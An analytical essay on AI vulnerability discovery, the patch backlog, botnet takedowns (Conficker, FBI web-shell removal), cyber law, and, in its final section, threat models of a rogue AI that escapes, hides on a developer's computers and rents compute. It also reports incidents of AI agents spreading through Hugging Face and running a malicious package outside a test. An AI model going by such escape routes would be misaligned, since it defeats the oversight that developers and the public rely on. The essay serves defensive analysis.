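In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month*. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries joined later.

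The partners searched their own products, and within about a month they and Anthropic had found 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Armbruster's *AI Found 10,000 Flaws. Can You Patch Them?* Anthropic also searched open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse. It keeps a public tally of what has happened to the flaws it found there.

### From discovery to installation

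A finding starts as a candidate, something a Claude model flags as a flaw. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the software's maintainers. Anthropic sends other candidates straight to maintainers without this check. The table gives the totals that Anthropic (2026) published for 2 November.

| Stage | Who does the work | Total by 2 November 2026 |
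|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Claude models | 37,966 candidates |
| Checking | Outside security firms | 6,376 reviewed, 6,009 confirmed |
| Disclosure | Anthropic and the firms | 5,087 reported, of which 3,225 went straight to maintainers |
| Acknowledgement | Maintainers | 3,635 |
| Writing, testing and releasing a fix | Maintainers | 629 |
| Installation | Everyone who runs the software | No count |

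Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them, or less than 2% of the candidates. Anthropic says the outside review limits how many flaws it can report. But the firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, and only 1,862 of those had gone on to a maintainer by that route. Some of the other 4,147 were probably duplicates of known bugs. Anthropic says many confirmed flaws are still unreported because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them.

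A Claude model found one of the flaws, CVE-2026-5194, in wolfSSL, an encryption library that other companies build into their products, often small devices such as routers. The flaw let an attacker forge the certificates that a device uses to check what it is connecting to, and it scored 9.1 out of 10 for severity. After the flaw was checked and reported, wolfSSL's developers had to write a fix, test it and release a new version.

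A new version of wolfSSL does not protect a router that still contains the old one. The router's manufacturer has to build the new version into its own software, test the result and offer it to customers. A customer such as a hospital may then wait for a maintenance window, a scheduled period when staff can safely take equipment out of service. If a contract lets only the supplier change the equipment, the hospital has to wait for the supplier too. AI can help with the code at several of these steps, but it cannot bring the maintenance window forward or change the contract.

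### A growing queue

By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97, according to totals quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Between then and 2 November, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. The number waiting for a patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At 23 a week, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch them all, even if Anthropic reported no more.

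The pace may have improved in the autumn. VulnCheck, a security company, counted 202 fixed flaws about five months into the project. If its count is comparable with Anthropic's, about two thirds of the 629 patches came in the last two months or so. At that rate, clearing the queue would take closer to two years.

Many of the unpatched flaws were recent, but that explains only part of the queue. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those flaws would still have had no patch more than five months later. Some may never get one, because maintainers sometimes decide that a real bug is not worth fixing, and Anthropic may not know about every fix. Even so, many maintainers evidently need longer than 90 days, the industry's usual wait between discovering a flaw and publishing it. Anthropic follows this practice, under which a flaw that is patched sooner is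 published about 45 days after the patch.

More AI systems searching for flaws would only lengthen this queue. That weakens the argument from numbers, because a side with 99 times as many AI systems gains little if they all depend on the same few maintainers. A rogue AI doesn't have to wait for maintainers and can use a flaw as soon as it finds one.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier writes that there is "something fishy" about the data and that Anthropic's refusal to release details is a big problem. He also denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models.

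Anthropic's public ledger partly answers the complaint about details. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the details that does not reveal them. When Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that they have not changed. But a hash cannot show that a flaw is real or serious, so outsiders still have to trust most of the totals.

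### Maintainers' time

Many maintainers of widely used software receive little or no pay. Anthropic's May update, quoted by longform.social, says they were already facing "a deluge of low-quality, AI-generated bug reports". Several told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity. Some asked it to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design patches.

A false report can take as long to check as a real one, because the maintainer often has to try to reproduce the flaw to tell them apart. Suppose each check takes an hour. If 94% of reports are real, as in the sample that the outside firms reviewed, a maintainer needs about 106 hours to identify 100 real flaws, before fixing any of them. If only 5% are real, it takes 2,000 hours. The sender can produce another thousand reports for very little money.

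Anthropic's reports are much better than that, though the 94% includes flaws that were already reported or that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. It also excludes the 63% of reports that went straight to maintainers. Some of those maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. In the other cases, Anthropic skipped outside review to avoid delay, which left more of the checking to the maintainers. By November, maintainers had not acknowledged 1,452 of the reports, or 29%.

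Sending a proposed patch with each report would save maintainers some work, and the systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge could write patches quickly. But a maintainer still has to read each patch and decide whether it is safe, because a bad one could break the software for everyone who uses it.

### Where repairs went faster

Some of Glasswing's partners fixed their own products quickly. Armbruster reports that Mozilla released version 150 of its Firefox browser with 271 fixes, compared with about 25 in a normal release. The security company Palo Alto Networks disclosed more than five times its usual number of flaws in one batch.

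The British government has had similar results. Paul Chichester of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said AI was finding flaws in government systems that would previously have taken "weeks or months" to find (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*). By October two pilot schemes had helped find and fix more than 1,000 flaws, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. These are the organisations' own figures, and they do not show how serious the flaws were.

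Each of these organisations controls the software it is repairing and pays people to work on it. Mozilla can send an update directly to most of its users' browsers. By contrast, responsibility for the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported is split among 680 projects and an unknown number of companies that use their code. Both groups had help from the same kind of AI, so the difference suggests that much of the delay comes from divided responsibility and a shortage of people.

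### Patch lag and the time to exploitation

Once a flaw is public, attackers can use it against anyone who has not installed the patch. In May 2025 the NCSC warned that the time between disclosure and exploitation had "already shrunk to days" and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further.

Patching takes far longer in some sectors, averaging 491 days in health care. If that period starts when the patch comes out and the finder publishes the details 45 days later, attackers can read about the flaw for 446 days before a typical health-care organisation fixes it.

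The comparison is rough because a few machines that nobody updates can greatly raise an average, and attackers never use many of the flaws that become public. But even if hospitals patched ten times as fast, they would still take seven weeks.

Some equipment is very hard to patch. In its annual report, published in November 2026, the NCSC warns about old systems in sectors such as energy that were not designed to connect to the internet. Sam Thornton of the security company Bridewell told ITPro, in *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, that older operational systems may be difficult to patch or unable to run modern protections. He also named health care among the sectors where an attack does the most harm. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC expects that by 2028 attackers will probably use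 AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure.

Early access to Mythos gave defenders only a limited head start. Happe, Cito and Wachter write in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) that OpenAI released GPT-5.5, a model with comparable capabilities, in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Guardrails on a public model may prevent attackers from using it fully. But even a six-month head start would be too short for an organisation that takes 491 days to install a patch.

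### The NCSC's warning

On 21 September 2026 Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned that defenders cannot use AI the way attackers do. His post, *One does not simply defend agentically* (NCSC, 2026), opens with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are all technical and defenders' are all political. An attacker asks, for example, whether a particular flaw has a working exploit.

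*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) argues that an attacker's AI can usually tell whether it has succeeded, because the exploit works or it doesn't, while a defender's AI often has no such signal. The defender's AI also acts on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent, so someone has to weigh each action and answer for it. Chismon wrote that some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence that both take down the company's IT, except that the board can't reprimand an attacker.

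Chismon concluded that AI-enabled attacks would grow while autonomous defence might struggle to keep up. This was an experienced official's judgement, and he offered no measurements of either side's progress.

The contrast is also less sharp for an attacker that needs to stay hidden. Chismon gives avoiding detection as an example of a technical problem, but an intruder often cannot tell whether anyone has noticed it. A rogue AI that depends on secrecy would also have to act without a clear signal, and a mistake could end its whole operation.

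Chismon's argument is strongest for patching. Staff delay patches because they cannot be sure what will break, as the hospitals hit by Slammer did in 2003. He wants researchers to find ways to prove that supposedly low-risk actions are low-risk. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* gives two of his examples. AI might analyse traffic logs to show that an organisation knows every route its clients use to connect, or examine a program to establish every network connection it could make. Staff could then block everything else without fear of breaking anything.

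Reliable proofs of this kind would shorten the stages that now wait for people, so they might do more good than another model that finds flaws. Until they exist, Chismon recommends starting with uses where the AI only advises a person, such as summarising threat intelligence. He also warns organisations not to wait for autonomous defence before improving their ordinary security.

When Chismon wrote, software makers had been releasing patches at record rates for months, and nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. But by late November the NCSC had observed a significant increase in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. The attackers were people using AI agents designed for security testing, often with cheap open-weight models. They broke into some systems, and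 some services went down.

None of these attacks used a new flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that, according to the NCSC, the agents mostly exploited simple weaknesses such as default passwords, leaked credentials and configuration mistakes. Patching would not have stopped most of the attacks. Organisations can change a default password without a maintainer, an outside reviewer or a new release, but many still had not done it.

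### Fixing each flaw once for everyone

The optimistic reply is that attackers and defenders can both use AI to find flaws, but only defenders fix them. NCC Group, a security company, quotes an expert who says this reduces the scope for attack. He adds that defenders can use the best models more easily, because attackers must avoid exposing themselves. A single patch can protect everyone who uses the software, so defenders could in principle remove flaws faster than attackers find new ones.

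Tidy, in *AI hacking tools like Mythos can be 'net positive'*, reports that Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, has also said advanced AI tools can be a "net positive". IT Security Guru (2026) quotes an industry comment that AI could help clear decades of accumulated flaws, though the comment also stresses the need for quick patching. Happe and colleagues think AI favours attackers in the short term but may eventually make good defence more widely available.

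Optimists and pessimists therefore disagree more about how long the dangerous period will last than about the direction. Its length depends partly on whether maintainers remove old flaws faster than people write new ones. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in Global Security Mag, points out that every additional service gives attackers more to search, and that AI can now examine services that were once too much trouble to search.

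Repairing known flaws depends even more on installing the patches. Suppose a company runs a faulty program on 200 machines, and each independently has a 99% chance of having the patch. On average two machines lack it, and the chance that at least one does is 87%, so an intruder who needs only one unpatched machine would probably still have a way in.

The same 99% patch rate would help far more against a worm that picks its targets at random, because the worm would find victims 100 times more slowly. Slammer's doubling time would have risen from 8.5 seconds to about 14 minutes, giving administrators time to install filters. Patching most machines can thus protect the internet as a whole while leaving individual organisations exposed.

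If an organisation cannot tolerate a single break-in, the last few unpatched machines matter most, and they are often the ones that staff have forgotten or cannot patch. The organisation can disconnect those machines from the internet or replace them, but either may take longer than writing the patch did.

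## Botnet takedowns by working group and court order

A patch also comes too late for a computer that an attacker already controls. A botnet is a network of computers that someone has infected with malicious software and controls remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. The controller can use it to send spam, overload websites or install more malicious software. Defenders trying to break up a botnet must deal with thousands or millions of machines whose owners are also victims.

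The defenders working to take down a botnet usually outnumber the people running it by a wide margin. Botnet takedowns therefore give some idea of how much effort it takes a law-abiding majority to coordinate, obtain legal authority and gather enough proof to act.

### How Conficker received its instructions

The worm Conficker appeared on 21 November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft released a patch for the Windows flaw it exploited. A year later, between five and thirteen million computers were still infected with one of its early versions. The fullest account of the response is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security. It draws on interviews with 15 of the defenders, who also reviewed the draft, so it largely reflects their own assessment of their work.

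Older botnets looked for instructions at a few fixed web addresses, which defenders could find and block. Conficker instead calculated a list of 250 addresses every day. Every copy produced the same list, and so could the worm's author, who needed to register only one of the addresses to send out new instructions. The defenders had to block all 250. (Nobody knew whether the author was one person or several.)

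Researchers soon worked out the calculation and could predict the lists. They registered addresses and pointed them at sinkholes, servers that record which infected machines connect. But they could not tell those machines to delete the worm, because Conficker accepted only instructions carrying the author's digital signature.

In late 2008 the security company FireEye began registering the addresses used by a botnet called Srizbi. It stopped after about two weeks because of the cost, and Srizbi's controllers regained control of the botnet. The effort against Conficker began similarly. Piscitello (2010), in *Conficker Summary and Review*, recounts that a company called Support Intelligence was registering 500 addresses a day at its own expense.

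In February 2009 the defenders found a cheaper method. An organisation called a registry manages all the web addresses with a given ending, such as .com or .cn. The registries agreed to block Conficker's addresses directly, and ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, waived its fees. When the Conficker Working Group announced itself on 12 February, it had already secured every address on the worm's lists for the next ten days.

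### From 250 addresses to 50,000

The worm's author responded within weeks. Conficker C, a major rewrite that appeared in late February, would generate 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April. These addresses used more than 100 domain endings, most of them national, compared with at most eight in earlier versions. The group had less than three weeks to win over the registries that ran those endings.

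The group also made mistakes with the shorter lists. In March it missed two addresses, or three according to another passage in the Rendon Group's report, mainly through human error. The worm's author upgraded nearly a million machines to Conficker C, some of them through the missed addresses.

At 250 a day, the list for March contained 7,750 addresses, so a group that missed two had blocked 99.97% of them. With a daily list of 50,000, the same error rate would leave about 13 addresses unblocked each day.

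Each gap in the longer list was worth less, however, because a machine with Conficker C tried only 500 of the 50,000 addresses each day. If every machine chose its 500 at random, an author who registered m addresses would reach a fraction of about

1 − 0.99^m

of the machines that day.

| Addresses the author registers | Share of Conficker C machines reached in a day |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 13 | 12% |
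| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

In the last row, the group blocks 99% of the list and the author registers all the remaining addresses. Blocking that much would be almost useless. Reaching even 1% of the machines might have been enough for the author, because Conficker C also let infected machines pass updates directly to each other. Some members of the group suspected that the 50,000 addresses were a decoy to use up their time.

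On 1 April the group blocked every address and nothing happened. About a week later, the worm's author sent out another version from machine to machine, bypassing the blocked addresses. This version installed a spam program and a fake antivirus program, then removed itself on 3 May. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that close to a million people paid between $50 and $100 for the fake antivirus.

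Members of the group thought their greatest success was keeping the botnet's author from controlling it. That is fair for the millions of machines with the early versions, which the author seems to have abandoned, but less true of Conficker C, which did receive new instructions. The Rendon Group adds that the author did not seem to have tried very hard, and some of its interviewees thought a determined author would have gotten around the group's efforts.

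### The price of coordination

The working group listed 30 member organisations, and by late March about 300 people were on its main mailing list. This was too many to make decisions quickly, and some members worried that the worm's author was reading their messages. In mid-March the group split into subgroups, and a core of about a dozen people made the main decisions. The subgroups worked faster but did not always tell each other what they were doing.

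Most members were volunteers, and many worked nights and weekends. Nobody could give them orders, because they could leave. They were commercial competitors, and they quarrelled over who could talk to reporters. Several thought that two or three paid staff, a small expense for the companies involved, might have kept the group from missing some of the addresses.

The group's size also exaggerates how many people were available, since a majority of 300 to 1 means much less if the same 300 people have to deal with every opponent. When the Rendon Group asked whether the security community could have handled two threats like Conficker at once, one member said it would have found a way. Another said there was "no chance", and a third thought the community had already failed, because a botnet called Zeus had grown while everyone was busy with Conficker.

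Legal requirements varied by country, and some national registries refused to block addresses without a court order. Piscitello warns that even a one-day delay could hinder the response when the worm produces a new list of addresses every day. But defenders could calculate the lists in advance, and eventually registered addresses months ahead. A court that needs two weeks causes no delay if it receives the list a month early. Legal delays were most dangerous just after the worm's author changed the calculation, when defenders had the least warning.

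The work could go much faster with fewer checks, as it did at China's registry. Once the Chinese authorities agreed to help, they easily shut down all the affected addresses. According to some analysts, they even took over addresses that already had owners, without investigating them first. Elsewhere, defenders investigated each such case. One address on the worm's list belonged to Southwest Airlines, and millions of infected machines might have overwhelmed the airline's website on 13 March. The airline redirected the address to a sinkhole beforehand. The group wrongly shut down a few legitimate sites but soon restored them, so its checks seem to have protected bystanders with tolerable drawbacks.

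No regulator oversaw these shutdowns. Afterwards ICANN set up a procedure through which a registry can ask to be excused from a contract rule during a security emergency, even if it has already acted. The registry does not have to wait for approval, but it must still explain its actions. The procedure covers only contracts with ICANN and does not excuse a registry from national law.

### Why the machines stayed infected

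Blocking the addresses cut infected machines off from the worm's author but did not remove the worm. Group members who counted cleaning the machines as a goal called that effort an "absolute failure" or said they had "barely even touched" it.

Many owners did not know their machines were infected, because Conficker used few computing and network resources. The worm also turned off automatic updates and blocked access to security companies' websites. It could return on a USB stick after an owner had cleaned the machine, and it reinfected some hospital equipment this way. People with counterfeit copies of Windows were less likely to install patches, partly because some avoided Microsoft's update service.

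Money was also a problem, because some companies would pay to clean up their own networks but nobody had a reason to pay for cleaning the internet as a whole. The working group could see infected machines connecting to its sinkholes, but it had no authority over them and had to rely on internet providers to contact the owners.

Six years after the worm appeared, nearly a million machines were still infected. If five million were infected at the end of 2009, the low end of estimates, the number had halved about every two years. Asghari and colleagues used the sinkhole records to compare 62 countries. Differences in technological development and the use of unlicensed software explained much of the variation in infections. National centres that helped people clean infected computers had no visible effect.

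Such centres may still be useful. Staff at the German centre said much of their country's response to Conficker came before the centre opened. Internet providers may also have ignored the worm because its author could no longer use it. But the neglected machines remained easy targets, and some also had GameoverZeus, malware from another botnet. Containing Conficker gave defenders years to clean up, but many owners never cleaned their machines.

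### Removing malware under a warrant

American investigators have deleted malicious software from private computers under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs search warrants. Before 2016, a judge could generally authorise a search only in the judge's own district. A botnet might span dozens of districts, so investigators could have needed a separate warrant in each.

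The 2016 amendment lets one judge authorise remote searches of computers outside the judge's own district if somebody has used technology to conceal where the computers are, or if investigators are looking into damage to computers in five or more districts. The judge must also have authority in a district where activities related to the crime may have occurred.

Under the amendment, investigators still need probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing they will find evidence of a crime or something used to commit one. They must also make reasonable efforts to notify the owners. The rule gives them no authority under other countries' laws, which would have been a serious limitation against Conficker because many of its infections were in Asia and Brazil.

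The FBI used this power in 2021 against hackers who had broken into Microsoft Exchange, email software that organisations run on their own servers. The hackers had left web shells, small programs that let them return and send the server commands. The Justice Department dates the break-ins to January and February. Microsoft announced the flaws and released patches in March, and on 10 March the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency published a joint warning.

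Owners removed web shells from thousands of computers, but hundreds remained at the end of March. On 13 April, with a Houston magistrate's approval, the FBI deleted as many of the rest as it could. This was 34 days after the joint warning and about 2.5 to 3.5 months after the first break-ins.

The FBI connected to the web shells and sent a command through them. Hunton's *Court Authorizes FBI to Remove Web Shells from Compromised Microsoft Exchange Servers* (2021) explains that the FBI designed the command to delete only the web shells. The FBI also copied the web shells as evidence. It acted without informing the servers' owners or getting their consent, according to TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers*.

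The narrow command reduced the risk to innocent owners, but the Justice Department warned that they might still have to patch their servers and expel the hackers. Anyone who had used a web shell to install a different backdoor during those months could still get in.

The legal process caused only part of the delay. The FBI acted after most owners had had a chance to clean their own servers, so it had to enter hundreds of computers rather than thousands. Waiting probably spared many owners a government intrusion, but it also gave the hackers more time on the servers whose owners did nothing.

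The legal power was useful because anyone who could reach the web shells and knew how to use them could control them. A warrant would not have supplied the digital signature that Conficker required. Some members of the working group thought an expert could still hijack the worm, but only with considerable effort.

The FBI has used court-approved removal in at least two larger campaigns since then. In 2023–2024 it removed malware from a botnet of home and small-office routers that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group the US government links to China, had used to disguise its activity. Many of the routers were too old to receive security updates, so deleting the malware could not protect them permanently. In 2025 the Justice Department announced the removal of PlugX, a program for controlling other people's computers. Investigators used PlugX's own self-delete command, which is about as narrow as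 such an action can be.

### Proof needed to disable, accuse or retaliate

All of these defenders could disable malicious code without first identifying a culprit. The Conficker group needed to know how the worm calculated its addresses and whether anyone legitimate owned them. In the Exchange operation, investigators needed probable cause to believe that the web shells were evidence or tools of a crime. Several hacking groups had exploited the flaws, but investigators did not have to determine which of them had installed a particular web shell.

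Probable cause is a lower standard than "more likely than not", and experts can often identify malicious code with much greater confidence than that, so meeting the standard of proof is rarely the main difficulty in disabling it. It takes longer to find the affected machines, test a command that will not damage them and persuade a judge that the plan is narrow enough.

Naming a culprit requires evidence that connects the code to a person or organisation. The first version of Conficker checked for a Ukrainian keyboard, and some analysts suspected that the author came from Ukraine and wanted to avoid breaking local law. That was a reasonable lead but far from proof, since anyone could have added the check. Microsoft's $250,000 reward had not led to a public identification by the time the Rendon Group wrote its report. In 2011 police in several countries arrested people connected with the fake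 antivirus, but selling a product through a botnet doesn't prove that the seller built the botnet.

A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt and a record of who has handled the evidence. Some private experts were reluctant to help the police with Conficker because they did not want to become part of a court case. A company or government can publicly accuse someone with less evidence, but risks its reputation if it is wrong.

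Retaliation needs the strongest evidence because it is meant to punish whoever is responsible. If the target is a hostile government, investigators have to show that the attackers acted for it, which they may not be able to tell from the code. International law has no agreed standard of evidence for this. The formula used for missile defence illustrates how much more certain a defender should be before retaliating than before deleting a file. If deleting a harmless file by mistake does one fiftieth as much harm as leaving a real web shell in place, the defender should delete any file with a probability above 1/51, or about 2%, of being a web shell. If retaliating against the wrong country does ten times as much harm as leaving an attack unanswered, the defender should retaliate only when the probability of having identified the right country is above 10/11, or about 91%.

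A rogue AI with no human sponsor would leave defenders nobody to retaliate against, so they could often act with only the proof needed to disable it. They might still have to find out whose computers it was running on, which took four days after Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 attack.

### Why companies may not hack back

Hacking back means breaking into an attacker's computers to stop an attack, recover stolen data or take revenge. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, with no exception for victims. A company can disconnect an intruder from its own network but may not follow the intruder onto someone else's. Many other countries have similar laws.

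Supporters of changing the law argue that the police cannot deal with every attack and that victims often see what is happening long before anyone else. One member of the Conficker group said, "Playing only defense is no longer an option." Rodney Joffe, who later led the group, wrote in Canada's *National Post* that laws against running programs on other people's computers had prevented scientists from releasing "the equivalent of vaccines". By this argument, the law stops people who could help but has little effect on criminals, who ignore it.

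Opponents worry most about mistakes. Attackers usually work through other victims' machines, as OpenAI's agents did, so a company that hits back at the computer attacking it may damage a hospital or a school. An attacker could cause this deliberately by routing an attack through a target it wanted harmed. Companies might also destroy evidence, interfere with a police operation or provoke a foreign government. Even a repair can do damage. Welchia, which patched computers without permission, jammed the Navy's network.

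Much of the disagreement is about whether private companies can identify the right machine and act on it without harming others. A company that only deletes a known web shell creates far less risk than one that tries to disable an attacker's server. But a law would have to define the safe actions in advance, and a company under attack has an incentive to interpret that definition broadly. Investigators who seek a warrant have to explain their plan to a judge, who does not have that incentive.

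The Exchange operation divided the work sensibly. Private companies helped find and patch the flaws, owners cleaned most of the servers, and the government entered the rest with a judge's approval. This arrangement is too slow for an attack that does its damage within hours. Faster court approval would help without giving every company the power to break into other people's machines, though investigators would still need to know which machines to list in their request.

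### The law on sharing information

Companies can legally warn each other, but members of the Conficker group feared that antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, might apply to their work. They also complained that they passed information to the US government and got little back. The government's cyber emergency team did not join the group's mailing list until mid-March 2009, months after the worm appeared.

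The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 dealt with some of these concerns. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists its protections. Companies that share information about threats under the act are exempt from antitrust liability for doing so, and they keep their legal privilege and trade secret protection. Freedom of information laws do not apply to what they share, and federal agencies can use it only for cybersecurity purposes. The act also lets companies monitor their systems and take "defensive measures", which do not include breaking into or seriously harming someone else's system without consent.

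The law expired on 30 September 2025, at the start of a government shutdown, and Congress revived it in November. It lapsed again at the end of January 2026, and a bill signed on 3 February renewed it retroactively, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). In early November, DiMolfetta confirmed in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) that the latest extension lasts until 11 December 2026.

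The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the cyber information sharing law through 2035 and add provisions on using AI for cybersecurity. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that the Senate had not yet begun debating its own version. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the law, has held up a long-term renewal because he wants it to address free speech concerns, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

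Industry groups say the uncertainty endangers Gold Eagle, a new Treasury Department clearinghouse through which companies and government agencies are supposed to find and patch flaws together. These groups have an interest in legal protection, and there is little evidence of how much information sharing would stop without it. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) says the lapse in autumn 2025 appeared to have only a limited effect on sharing. Companies may have expected Congress to renew the law soon, so ending it permanently could do more harm.

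Companies share information voluntarily under the sharing law. A separate rule would require larger companies in 16 critical sectors to report serious incidents to the government within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has occurred. The rule was under final review in October 2026 and will probably take effect in early 2027, according to The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). The reports could help investigators connect attacks on different companies, but OpenAI's agents spent less than 72 hours inside Hugging Face, so a company could meet the deadline and still report a similar attack after it had ended.

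## A rogue AI population that must hide and pay for its computers

The people behind the Conficker worm paid nothing for computers because it ran on its victims' machines, where it used so little computing power that many owners never noticed. Running an advanced AI model secretly on other people's computers would be much harder, because the model needs expensive specialised processors and keeps them busy while it runs.

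*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, 2024), published by METR, is about AI systems that spread by copying themselves. Vermeer's RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) explains that in such scenarios an AI uses the internet to copy itself onto computers around the world and coordinate the copies. To do this, it has to obtain a copy of the model, earn or steal money, acquire processors, evade shutdown and grow.

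### Tests of the separate skills

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives results for many of these skills. The Institute set models simplified tasks, such as passing the identity checks that banks require and renting computers from a cloud provider. On 11 of its 20 tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

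The models were best at obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and to keep access to those machines. The Institute thought they were unlikely to succeed at replicating in the real world and had not seen any model try it without being told to.

A real attempt is harder than any single task because the AI has to complete several steps in a row. If there were four steps and it had a 60% chance at each, it would get through all four about 13% of the time. It could try again, but each failure could alert defenders. If one failed attempt in ten led defenders to catch it, the AI would have about a 60% chance of succeeding before being caught. If half did, the chance would fall to about 23%. Good monitoring therefore greatly reduces the AI's chance of success, even when it misses many attempts.

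A rogue AI based on a secret commercial model would have to steal the model's parameters, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model. According to outside data cited by the UK AI Security Institute, the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. The Institute also found that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling at least every eight months. At that rate, a defender with the best closed model could handle tasks at least 1.4 to 2 times as long as those a rogue with the best open model could handle. This lead is useful, but only defenders with access to the closed model have it.

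The attacks of 2026 suggest that models have since improved at the later steps. OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's systems, and an Anthropic model's malicious package ran on machines outside its test. But OpenAI's agents kept running on OpenAI's computers. Breaking into a machine and running commands there takes much less computing power than running a large model on it, so these incidents do not show that a model could keep itself running after leaving its developer's computers.

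### What a rogue could afford

Large companies own most of the computing power that a rogue would need. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about 25% of everything sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*

Epoch measures computing power in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia processor for AI. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned the equivalent of roughly 9 million H100s. If Google had 25% of the world's total and all five companies together had 71%, the other four had 46%. That implies a world total of about 20 million, with about 5 million owned by Google.

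Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the leading AI developers use. OpenAI was probably the largest user in December 2025, with the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s (90% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.19 million). It rents nearly all of that computing power.

OpenAI's spending suggests that computing costs roughly $17,000 a year for each H100, or $2 an hour. The company has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, so it spent around $17 billion in 2025. Its capacity grew from 386,000 H100s to 1.74 million during that year and averaged perhaps a million.

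The table shows how many H100s a rogue AI could rent at $2 an hour each. The incomes are assumptions, since there is no good evidence of how much one could earn or steal.

| Rogue's yearly income | H100s it could rent | OpenAI's advantage | The world's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 570 | 3,100 to 1 | 35,000 to 1 |
| $100 million | 5,700 | 310 to 1 | 3,500 to 1 |
| $1 billion | 57,000 | 31 to 1 | 350 to 1 |
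| $10 billion | 570,000 | 3 to 1 | 35 to 1 |

Christiano's example gave unaligned AI 1% of the world's resources. Renting 1% of the world's AI computing power would cost a rogue about $3.5 billion a year, and it would have to hide both the income and the spending. A rogue that has just escaped would probably start with far less than 1% of the world's resources. Resource shares alone do not predict who would win.

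### Busy computers and hidden guests

Most of the majority's computers are used for work other than defense. Epoch AI warns that Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, does not have all of Google's computing power available to it. By the estimates above, DeepMind uses less than a third. In 2025, OpenAI split its capacity about evenly between research and serving its users, who now number around a billion.

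A defender should therefore count only the computers it assigns to defence. OpenAI has about 310 times as much computing capacity as a rogue with $100 million a year, but it would have to assign about a third of one per cent of that capacity to defence to match the rogue. If it assigned 1%, it would have about 17,400 H100s, three times as many as the rogue, but at 0.1% it would have only a third as many.

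OpenAI could commit far more in an emergency. By pausing research, it could free about 870,000 H100s, half of its capacity, without interrupting service to its customers. But somebody would have to recognise the emergency and decide to pause. More computers would also do little for tasks that depend on people, such as the maintainers' review of patches.

A rogue AI might avoid paying for computers by running undetected on its developer's machines, as OpenAI's agents did in July. One per cent of OpenAI's capacity would cost about $305 million a year to rent. A rogue that secretly took this much would have more computing power than a rogue outside the company could rent with an income of $300 million. It also would not need to steal its own parameters, open a bank account or pass a cloud provider's identity checks.

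It would also be easier to stop once somebody noticed it, because a single company could cut it off without a warrant or another country's help. A rogue in this position has a reason to leave before anyone looks closely, but it would then have to find money and processors elsewhere. Keeping careful track of every processor inside a developer's data centres might do more to limit such a rogue than a larger defence outside them.

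### Growing on a thin margin

An escaped AI population can grow only if its copies bring in more money than their computers cost. Let r be a copy's monthly income divided by its monthly rent, and let s be the fraction of copies that defenders shut down each month. If the rogue spends everything on more computers, its population each month is the previous month's multiplied by

r × (1 − s)

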